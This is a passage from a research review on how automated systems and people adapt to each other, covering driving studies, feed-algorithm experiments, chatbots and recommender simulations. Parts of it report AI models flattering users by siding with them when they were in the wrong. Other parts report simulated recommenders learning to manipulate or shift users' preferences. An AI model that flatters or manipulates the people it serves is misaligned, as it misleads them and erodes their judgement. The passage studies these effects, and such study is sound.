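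*Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) reviews similar experiments. In one by de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij, the automated cars kept short headways. Drivers' median headway was 2.09 seconds when no other cars were automated and 1.35 seconds when all of them were. In another, by Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi, the automated cars left longer gaps, and drivers on the main road increased their own headway from 3 to 3.5 seconds. People may therefore drift towards the spacing around them, whether it is shorter or longer than their own. But near the on-ramps in that experiment, headways fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds, perhaps because traffic there was more congested.

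People may also follow an automated car closely because they trust it. In Reddy and colleagues' simulator experiment, 47 people drove behind a car that looked either automated or ordinary. In standing traffic, they stopped an estimated 1.5 metres closer to the car when it looked automated. The car's appearance had no statistically significant effect on the time gap they kept while moving.

Estimates of how much more closely people follow automated cars in real traffic vary widely. Zhang and colleagues found a median headway of 1.38 seconds behind Lyft's automated cars and 2.48 seconds behind ordinary ones. This comparison is weak because only 1% of the data came from people following automated cars, all in the right-hand lane in Palo Alto in 2019 and 2020. Most of the rest came from other roads in 2005 and 2006. Reddy and colleagues cite an analysis of Waymo's data by Wen, Cui and Jian that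 found a much smaller difference, 2.23 seconds behind automated cars and 2.38 behind ordinary ones.

Someone who follows a car closely because they expect it to drive well may be no more willing to take risks than before, but that expectation can be wrong. According to research that Reddy and colleagues cite, the most common crash between an automated car and a human driver happens when the human rear-ends the automated car while it is stopped.

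### Why drivers close the gap

One explanation is *perceptual adaptation*. After 20 minutes of following another vehicle at eight metres, a 50-metre gap looks long, much as 50 km/h feels slow after driving on a motorway. The driver may want the same gap as before but misjudge it.

After 20 minutes very close to another car without an accident, she may instead have concluded, perhaps without noticing, that short gaps are less dangerous than she thought.

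According to the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of *risk homeostasis*, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay near it. Louw and colleagues use this theory to explain their results. In their account, drivers become comfortable with short gaps during automation and carry their new limit of acceptable risk into manual driving.

Risk homeostasis explains closer following with anti-lock brakes better than it explains closer following after automated driving. Anti-lock brakes can make a given gap safer, so a driver can follow more closely at the same level of risk. A driver who has just taken over from an automated system has no such protection. Homeostasis predicts that she will follow more closely only if she now perceives less risk or her target level of risk has risen. Perceptual adaptation or learning could explain why she perceives less risk, so the three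 explanations don't entirely exclude one another.

Existing results don't settle the matter. The quick recovery in the German experiment suits perceptual adaptation, although lessons can fade too. The Leeds drivers still called half a second unsafe, so they hadn't consciously learned that it was safe. But the people who played a game were as strongly influenced as those free to watch the road, which is awkward for an explanation based on prolonged looking. New experiments could look for more specific signs:

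| Explanation | What changes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual adaptation | How long a gap looks | Drivers overestimate distances after automation, even if there was a near miss |
| Learning | How dangerous a gap seems | The effect grows with each uneventful trip and shrinks after a near miss |
| Risk homeostasis | How drivers reach their target level of risk | Drivers who have to keep a longer gap take more risks in other ways, such as speeding |

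If the driver is misjudging distance, her preference has not changed, and a display of her headway might be enough to correct her. If her target level of risk has risen, her preference has changed, and she would be content with the headway the display showed.

### Longer gaps and no change

Some studies found that automation led to longer headways or made no difference, but they often made a different comparison. *Driver's behavioral adaptation to Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)* (Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2014) compared simulator driving with ACC on and by hand. People kept safer headways with ACC, and the improvement was greater among those who already used such systems. This is reassuring about driving with ACC on, but it doesn't show how people drive after switching it off. Louw and colleagues also cite a 1997 experiment by Stanton, Young and McCaulder in which using ACC changed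 neither speed nor headway.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from real roads. In *Do adaptive cruise control and lane keeping systems make the longitudinal vehicle control safer?*, Varotto, Mons and colleagues (2022) studied ten people in the Netherlands who drove BMWs and Teslas for an average of 107 days and about 12,400 km each. They drove manually for the first month and could use adaptive cruise control and lane keeping for the next two. On motorways, they were less likely to be under one second behind the car ahead while adaptive cruise control was on.

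Once the researchers accounted for whether the system was on, short gaps were no more likely in the later months than in the first. The time since a driver had gone back to manual control made no difference either. A large after-effect like the one in the German experiment should have shown up here.

However, the test was coarse because it relied on ten drivers and a one-second threshold. If someone's usual gap shrank from 2 seconds to 1.7, the analysis probably wouldn't detect it. The systems also tended to avoid very short gaps, so drivers had less chance to get used to close following than in the simulators. The recordings do show how unusual the Leeds baseline was, since the gap was under one second about a third of the time when there was a vehicle ahead.

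Varotto and colleagues also describe an earlier road study by Pauwelussen and Feenstra, in which minimum gaps of less than a second rose from 32% of cases just before drivers switched ACC off to 65% just after. Drivers often switch the system off because they are about to change lanes or have caught up with slower traffic, and either could shorten the gap, so the increase may not be a sign of adaptation.

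### Weeks and months of use

Klauer, Han and colleagues analysed recordings of everyday driving with partial automation and counted more than eight hours of use as long-term exposure. In the Leeds and German experiments, each person used automation for only about 20 minutes.

Longer field trials have tended to measure attention. *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* describes a four-week trial in which ten volunteers used specially equipped cars as they would their own. In the last two weeks, they became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or use a device, and the increase was greater with adaptive cruise control on than in manual driving. Among specific behaviors, however, handling a phone and driving with both hands off the wheel became more likely only in manual driving.

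*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) also reports a four-week trial. It cites an earlier trial in which drivers of a Volvo S90 were more likely to disengage in these ways while the car was steering than while they were driving manually, but only later in the trial. Drivers who pay less attention accept more risk even if their headway stays the same.

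Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers, some of whom described a change in the risks they tolerated. Some followed other vehicles more closely to avoid disengaging adaptive cruise control (ACC). One usually drove 10 km/h below the speed limit but set ACC to the limit. Another parked much closer to objects when using a rear-view camera. The interviews can't show how common such changes are, and the Leeds experiment gives some reason to doubt that drivers can describe them accurately.

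### What happens when the setting is fixed

None of these studies tested a system that learned from its driver. The researchers fixed the gap in the Leeds and German simulators, and drivers chose from a few settings on the Dutch roads. A Leeds driver who got used to a half-second gap couldn't teach the car to follow at 0.4 seconds. The experiments show that people adapt to automation, at least briefly, but not that a learning system and its driver push each other towards shorter gaps.

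Researchers can explore that possibility with a model of mutual adaptation, but testing it would take a different experiment. They could give some drivers a cruise control that learns and others one with a fixed gap, then record how closely each car follows the one ahead over several months. They would also need to measure how closely the drivers follow when driving manually on days they haven't used the system, to avoid mistaking a six-minute after-effect for a lasting change.

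## Whether feeds and assistants change what people want

Tastes and opinions are harder to measure than the distance a driver keeps from the car ahead, and the feed that may be changing them also determines what people can react to.

Suppose cooking clips made up 40% of what a viewer watched in January and 80% in June. Three explanations would fit the same viewing history. The feed may have given her a taste for cooking. She may have always loved it, and the feed took five months to reflect that. Or the feed may now offer her little else, though she would happily watch travel and comedy too.

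If researchers randomly give some viewers a new feed and leave the others with the old one, later differences between the groups come from the feed. But a difference in what the groups watch may only reflect what each feed offered. To detect a change in taste or opinion, researchers have to measure something the feed doesn't control, such as survey answers or choices from a list that is the same for everyone.

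### Twenty minutes of one-sided recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube that let them measure viewing and opinions separately. They recruited 8,883 people in the United States for four experiments. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of real recommendations. The lists were either balanced, with two videos from each side, or slanted, with three of the four videos taking the same side as the one just watched.

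The slanted lists made liberals' choices 6 percentage points more liberal than balanced lists did, and conservatives' choices 12 points less liberal. However, choosing at random would have produced a similar change. A random chooser picks the side favored by the first slanted list 75% of the time. The chance of picking that side again from the next list is 62.5% overall, because picking an opposing video reverses the slant. Over four choices, the average is about 62%, compared with 50% for balanced lists. The mix of videos on offer can therefore explain the narrower viewing without any change in taste.

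Opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), slanted lists in one experiment made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and shifted moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The other effects on opinions about the two policies were too small to distinguish from chance. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme, and this made no detectable difference to their opinions. Almost 90% of them said they had learned something new, so they had probably paid attention.

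People watched for 23 minutes on average, and the researchers surveyed them immediately afterwards. The experiments are good evidence against rapid mass conversion, at least on these two issues. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments can't rule out effects that build up over months or occur in a small, susceptible group.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that also included other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it, on their own accounts, for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the study, so the experiment could test the effects of switching the algorithm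 on and of switching it off.

The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who stayed on the same one.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
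| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The second result is fairly firm because it comes from 3,759 people, enough to detect a reversal as large as the shift from switching it on.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed contained 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed. Some people who switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists. In a chronological feed, these people would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched saw in theirs. Long-standing users of the algorithm were presumably already following similar accounts, and they kept following them when it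 was switched off.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence for the change in opinions. A rise of 3.7 points among roughly 280 people means only about ten more people followed a conservative account. The experiment didn't directly test whether the new opinions would have faded without the algorithm, because nobody switched it on and then off again. The people who had actively chosen the chronological feed before the study may also have reacted differently for reasons the researchers couldn't measure.

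The experiment found a change in beliefs about current events but no significant change in party loyalty or in hostility between the parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. The effects seem to have been concentrated among Republicans and Independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected.

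The new follows are harder to classify, because someone who discovers an activist in the algorithmic feed may acquire a taste for such posts or may have found something she would always have liked. Either way, following the activist changes which posts she is shown from then on, even in a feed with no algorithm.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of hostile political posts on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025. They recruited 1,256 US users in the months before the 2024 election and changed only how prominent such posts were in their feeds. A language model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight signs of hostility towards the other party or towards democratic norms, such as support for partisan violence.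 For a week, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds or inserted extra ones into other people's.

People rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after the experiment. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The exact sizes are uncertain, and the first effect could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the two effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which supports the finding. About three-quarters of participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

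People's feelings towards a group had changed, but their habits showed little sign of changing. Time spent on X, likes and reposts did not differ significantly between the groups in the experiment. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100 while scrolling, but the survey the day after the experiment ended found no difference in emotions. That survey was too soon to show whether the warmer feelings lasted.

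*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test that ran for up to six months. A browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in the United States between September 2024 and February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, some of whom kept their normal feeds while the rest got one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum.

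Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers' broader index of hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small change. They tested ten main outcomes, so one could easily look significant by chance, but the similar finding by Piccardi and colleagues makes that explanation less likely here. The alternatives had no significant effects on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

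The experiment that altered feeds for months moved people no further than the one that lasted a week. The comparison is loose because the rankings and measures differed, and the longer study couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Still, the comparison gives no sign that small weekly shifts add up to large ones.

Stray and colleagues also found that people reported slightly worse experiences, mainly when the extension added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. People with altered feeds spent about 20 seconds less a day on Facebook and about 20 seconds more on X, and they were no more likely to drop out of the study. They evidently tolerated a feed they liked a little less, but the study didn't measure whether that tolerance grew over the six months.

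### How the feed results fit together

The best-known null results come from the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment in which chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. Participants also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, while Facebook users saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment in which showing people less content from sources that shared their politics also had no measurable effect on polarization.

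| Experiment | Length | Change to the feed | What changed in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of YouTube | 23 minutes | More videos from one side | Viewing, mostly because of what was available |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Three months | Algorithm switched off | A habit (time spent), but not political attitudes |
| X, 2023 | Seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Beliefs about current issues, and accounts followed |
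| X, 2023 | Seven weeks | Algorithm switched off | Nothing detectable in opinions or accounts followed |
| X, 2024 | One week | Fewer or more hostile posts | Feelings towards the other party |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Up to six months | Five alternative rankings | Feelings towards both parties, very slightly |

These results are compatible. The 2020 experiments removed something people were already used to, as did the half of the X experiment that found no effect on opinions. If an algorithm influences people early on, partly through the accounts they choose to follow, switching it off later may not undo the influence. The 2020 results therefore can't rule out that the algorithms had already influenced people. They don't show that this happened either, and the effect found in the other half of the X experiment may not apply, because Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 carried different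 content under different owners.

Gauthier and colleagues point out that experiments in which people stopped using Facebook altogether did have political effects. One in 2018 reduced polarization. People who leave a platform lose both the algorithm and the accounts they follow, so these results are consistent with the explanation based on follows. But they also gain free time and lose contact with friends, so many other things could have caused the effects.

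The experiments also measured different things. People can change their opinion of a criminal investigation in the news without changing their party loyalty. Switching on X's algorithm changed the overall mix of posts only moderately, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed from people's feeds about 91% of the posts the researchers considered most hostile. It isn't surprising that only the targeted change had a detectable effect on hostility. A shift as small as the one Stray and colleagues found would have been very hard to detect in the X experiment.

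### Advice that takes the user's side

A feed changes which posts people see, while an assistant responds to a person's own account of events. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of flattering responses. They first gave 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

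The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI model that either took their side or challenged them. Afterwards, everyone rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much the flattering version changed these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

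| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which is the more realistic test. Neither warmth of tone nor the label made a significant difference to these two ratings. People trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

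The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery, because they compared it with criticism. If endorsement raised people's sense of being right by half a point and criticism lowered it by half a point, the result would look the same as if endorsement had raised it by a full point and criticism had no effect. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people who became less willing to apologise may not have been in the wrong.

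People's beliefs about their own conduct changed, as did their intentions to act on those beliefs. The researchers measured both right after one reply or conversation and didn't check later whether people had made up with anyone.

People also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They may already have had this taste, since most people like being told they are right. It would become a habit only if they acted on it repeatedly, which a single session can't show. But ratings and return visits, which companies can use to train assistants, would favour the model that had made people less willing to apologise.

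### Picking up a machine's bias

Assistants can also affect judgements unrelated to the user's self-image. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. Interacting with a biased AI system made people's own judgements more biased, and this effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

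Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference partly to how people perceive AI and partly to AI systems' tendency to amplify bias. If the people whose judgements train a system lean slightly one way, the system may lean further that way, and its answers then shift its users' judgements in the same direction. A group of people with the same slight lean would have less bias to pass on.

These experiments concern judgement rather than preference. Someone who has learned to see neutral faces as unfriendly hasn't changed what she wants from other people. But she may start avoiding them, and a system that learns from her behaviour could easily record this as a preference for being alone.

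### Reliance and attachment

Research on attachment to chatbots covers longer periods, but its results are mixed. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week randomized experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants used a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and the experiment also varied what they talked about. Both factors influenced how emotionally dependent people became. People who initially trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, tended to become more dependent. The experiment is evidence that an assistant's design can affect attachment, but it can't show how people would have fared without a chatbot, because it only compared different kinds of chatbot use.

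*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a 21-day trial in which researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. A trial this small can miss modest effects, and it can't show much about a vulnerable minority. People who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with other people. That pattern relies on self-reports, and the desire for connection wasn't randomly assigned, so the trial can't show that this desire caused the differences.

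Surveys and other observational studies have found mixed results. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of how chatbots respond to extreme attachment, cites several studies that link the use of AI companions to greater loneliness on average, and to growing emotional dependence in a subgroup of users. It also cites work in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out companions, which could explain some of the links to loneliness. In an online community for people with AI partners, members described grief when a company replaced one version of a model with another. These members had plainly become attached to a particular product, but a community like this can't show how common such attachment is.

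*The User-In-Context Framework* cites a 2026 survey in which more frequent users were more emotionally attached. More attached users tended to have greater well-being but a less clear sense of self. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't establish which came first.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared existing questionnaires with young adults' own accounts of whether they depended on AI, and found that some questionnaires matched those accounts poorly, particularly those that relied on time spent. Someone could agree with the item "would like to use AI chatbots in my own job" simply because the tool is useful, so a rising score on it might show only that the assistant had improved. Another item, about feeling "uneasy, anxious, or upset" when unable to use a chatbot, is much closer to what most people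 mean by dependence.

### Evidence over months

The strongest experiments indicate that a feed can shift some people's opinions about current issues over several weeks, and that changing which posts it promotes can slightly alter how people feel about their opponents. The best evidence on assistants concerns people's judgements immediately after using one. None of these experiments directly tested whether a feed or an assistant changed people's tastes, which would have required giving people the same free choice before and after using it.

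The six-month feed study comes closest to showing what prolonged exposure does, but people answered its final survey while their feeds were still altered, so it can't separate a lasting change from a reaction to what they had seen that week. The controlled trials of assistants lasted three or four weeks, and many people have now used assistants for far longer. A randomized comparison over six months or a year could show whether people whose assistants constantly agree with them become less able to tolerate criticism from friends or learn to discount the flattery.

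Platforms are better placed than universities to run such studies, but the published results of their long holdout experiments mostly concern how much people used the service. These results describe habits and don't show whether users' tastes or opinions changed.

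## What happens when the system and the person adapt to each other

The drivers in the headway experiments adapted to systems that did not adapt to them. The simple calculation below uses invented figures for a commuter to show what could happen when both sides adapt, and how much the outcome depends on the assumptions about the driver.

### A gap that settles

Suppose her car starts with a headway of 2.0 seconds and she would like 1.4. The car learns from her corrections, so after each drive it moves half-way to the gap she wants. She also gets used to the car, so her wish moves a tenth of the way to the gap she has just experienced. If c is the car's gap and w is the gap she wants, the values for the next drive are

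c(next) = c + 0.5 (w − c)

w(next) = w + 0.1 (c − w)

| Drives completed | Car's gap (seconds) | Gap she wants (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Many | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The disagreement shrinks by 60% after every drive, until she and the car both settle at 1.5 seconds. By then, the car has shifted her preference by 0.1 seconds.

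They meet near her original preference because the car adapts five times as fast as she does. If she adapted five times as fast as the car, they would meet at 1.9 seconds. She would stop correcting the car in either case, so you couldn't tell the two cases apart from her overrides alone.

### A gap that keeps shrinking

Now suppose that she always wants a gap 0.1 seconds shorter than the one she is used to. Let h be the gap she is used to, starting at 1.5 seconds so that she again begins by wanting 1.4:

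c(next) = c + 0.5 (h − 0.1 − c)

h(next) = h + 0.1 (c − h)

| Drives completed | Car's gap (seconds) | Gap she wants (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| 40 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 70 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

After a quick first fall, the gap shrinks by the same small amount on every drive. To find that amount, suppose the car's gap has fallen below the one she is used to by some difference g. What she is used to then falls by 0.1g per drive, and the car's gap by 0.5(0.1 − g). For both to fall at the same rate, g must be 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083 seconds, which makes the fall per drive

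(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.6 ≈ 0.008 seconds

That is too little to notice on any one morning, but it adds up to half a second over 60 drives. The car also looks well adjusted throughout, because after the first few drives its gap stays within about 0.02 seconds of the gap she wants.

A minimum gap would stop the gap from shrinking further. If the manufacturer sets the minimum at one second, the car reaches it after about 62 drives, or three months of weekday mornings. She then gets used to one second and wants 0.9, so the minimum protects her from the shorter gap but leaves her slightly dissatisfied.

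The gap keeps shrinking because of the assumption that she always wants a little less than she is used to. Without it, the equations settle like the earlier pair. The gap would also stop shrinking at 1.4 seconds if she didn't get used to shorter gaps, and it wouldn't change at all if the car didn't learn. The simulator experiments in Leeds and Germany support the idea that drivers move towards a gap they have experienced, at least for a few minutes, but they give no evidence that drivers keep wanting shorter gaps.

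The gap could also stop shrinking because she tolerates small differences. When the car stops learning, she gets used to its current gap and wants one 0.1 seconds shorter. At 108 km/h that is a difference of three metres, which she may not bother to correct.

Slowing the car's learning is less effective than it sounds, because the speed of the change depends mainly on whichever side adapts more slowly, in this case the driver. If the car moved all the way to the gap she wanted after every drive, instead of halfway, the gap would shrink by 0.009 seconds per drive, hardly faster than before. If she got used to gaps half as quickly, it would shrink by 0.0045 seconds per drive. Designers also have good reason to let a car learn fast. Zhao and colleagues found that adjusting the gap during the drive was essential when the traffic or the driver's mood changed.

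### Three causes of drift

The commuter's loop mixes several processes that call for different remedies.

*Exposure* can change people even if the system learns nothing. A cruise control fixed at one second would still accustom her to one second. Similarly, people tend to like things more as they become familiar, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) cites research on advertising and audiovisual content in which each further exposure raised liking by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

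*Learning without foresight* can still change a person's preferences, because it determines what she sees. A feed that always shows the clip a viewer is most likely to click on next is optimized only for that click, not for changing her tastes. But if she clicks on travel clips slightly more than on others, the feed will show her more of them, and if familiarity makes her like them more, her next clicks will reinforce that pattern.

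*Planning* adds a reason to change her. Suppose she clicks on 60% of travel clips and 40% of gossip clips, and every gossip clip she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next one by 10 percentage points, up to 90%. Travel clips have no such effect. A system that shows her only one kind can expect these totals:

| Clips shown | Clicks on travel | Clicks on gossip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
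| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

A system that maximises clicks over ten clips, rather than only the next click, shows the viewer gossip instead of travel. Gossip gets fewer clicks at first but makes her easier to satisfy later. Nobody has to program the system to manipulate her, because the reward counts her future clicks regardless of how she came to make them. Over a long enough horizon, that includes the extra clicks gained by changing her preferences.

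Shortening the horizon removes that benefit, but the system still affects her. If it maximised only the next click, it would show her nothing but travel, and she would get used to that. Short horizons also have other drawbacks, as YouTube and Facebook found when brief tests favoured a worse feed. A long horizon could also lead the system to introduce her to documentaries that she would come to love and be glad to have found.

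*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple reinforcement learning program that planned ahead learned to tamper with users' political preferences. The simulated users became more polarised when they saw opposing views, an effect that other researchers had found on social media. The result shows that a recommender can discover such a strategy if people react in that way, but Sparr says his own simulations don't prove that real systems are doing it.

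### Simulated feeds that narrow

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied when a loop like this settles and when it runs away. They call a user's interests *degenerate* if they can move arbitrarily far from where they started. In their simplest model, a user's interest μ in an item changes each time the item appears:

μ(next) = (1 + k) μ + b

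The constant b is a fixed push, and k sets how the change depends on the current interest. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If k is above 0, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at −b/k. If k is 0, interest drifts by b each time, much like the commuter's gap in the second example.

Jiang and colleagues dismiss the case of k = 0 because a real value would practically always be slightly above or below zero. The same objection applies to the shrinking gap, since a driver is unlikely to want exactly 0.1 seconds less at every distance. If she wanted 0.1 seconds less when she was used to a gap of 1.5 seconds, but smaller reductions as the gap shortened and none once she was used to one second, the gap would settle at one second even without a floor.

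Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user and five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100. A click changed the user's interest in an item by a small amount specific to that item, and not clicking changed it by the same amount in the other direction. Four of the five recommenders soon narrowed both the items shown and the user's strongest interests to the same five items. The fifth chose at random and learned nothing from the user, but the user's interests still drifted, though much more slowly.

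Among the other recommenders, those that knew more about the user narrowed her interests faster. One that knew her current interests perfectly narrowed them faster than two that had to learn them from her clicks. The fastest knew which interests would change most quickly and chose items on that basis. Adding a little randomness to the recommender that knew her current interests perfectly sped up the narrowing, because it happened to find items in which her interest grew faster. Adding more randomness slowed the narrowing. Constantly adding new items also slowed it, provided the recommender tried them out.

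Lankireddy and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different model, in which users' tastes shift towards what the system recommends. Algorithms that mostly showed what already seemed best could polarise users' preferences. But under certain conditions, the system learned people's preferences correctly despite wrongly assuming that those preferences never changed.

### Behaviour can narrow while tastes stay the same

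People can end up consuming a narrower range of things even if their tastes don't change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. When the researchers trained a recommender once, similar users' choices briefly became more alike, then returned to the level that ideal recommendations would have produced. When they retrained it after every round, on choices that its own recommendations had influenced, users' choices became more alike than was good for them. Users whose choices converged most tended to get the least value from the platform.

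The finding that retraining makes people too similar depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Chaney and colleagues' simulation compared each user with whoever the recommender currently considered most similar. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) spent months reproducing it for *Simulation as Experiment*. They at first compared users whose true tastes were most similar, a difference of one line among hundreds of lines of code. With that measure, two of the main recommenders made users less alike than ideal recommendations did. Both measures are reasonable, so the simulation alone can't establish the finding.

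*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer simulation, which starts from records of purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music service. The researchers simulated two more years of choices, retraining eight kinds of recommender every month and varying how often people followed the recommendations.

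At the end of the two years, the music listeners who had followed recommendations more often had spread their listening more evenly, but everyone's consumption had become less diverse over time. The same researchers had reported in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) that the loop increases individual diversity. Four months later, they called such apparent increases illusory.

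The later paper attributes the decline to the feedback loop, but its own results cast some doubt on this. Diversity fell at every simulated rate of following recommendations, including zero. If people who ignore the recommender also narrow their choices, much of the decline must come from the rules for how simulated people choose on their own. Those rules drew 40% of the options from a user's past purchases and another 40% from popular items.

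The clearest effect of recommendations was on the market as a whole. With one recommender, sales inequality between Amazon products rose from 0.71 when nobody followed its suggestions to 0.95 when everybody did, on a scale where 1 means a single product gets all the sales. Concentration rose more and more slowly over time and seemed to be approaching a limit, though that limit may be undesirable.

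### Incentives that short-sighted training hides

If planning gives a system a reason to change people, an obvious precaution is to train it to optimize only for the next reaction. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this works. They call an incentive *hidden* when it exists but the learner doesn't act on it.

In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its previous choice as well as its current one:

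| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A program that maximizes only its current score should therefore defect, and the basic learners of this kind nearly always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Each learner was still trained to maximise only its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored better when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, giving up some immediate reward for more later, although nobody had changed the reward.

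Another short-sighted method failed even without an outer loop, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it tended to repeat its choices, it usually cooperated right after cooperating, and it credited the current choice with a reward that the previous one had earned.

The researchers also built a toy news feed whose only task was to predict what users would click on. Showing someone an article always increased their interest in the topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With the outer loop, the feed's predictions improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The outer loop increased these changes in feeds whose predictions were more than 60% accurate and reduced them in less accurate feeds.

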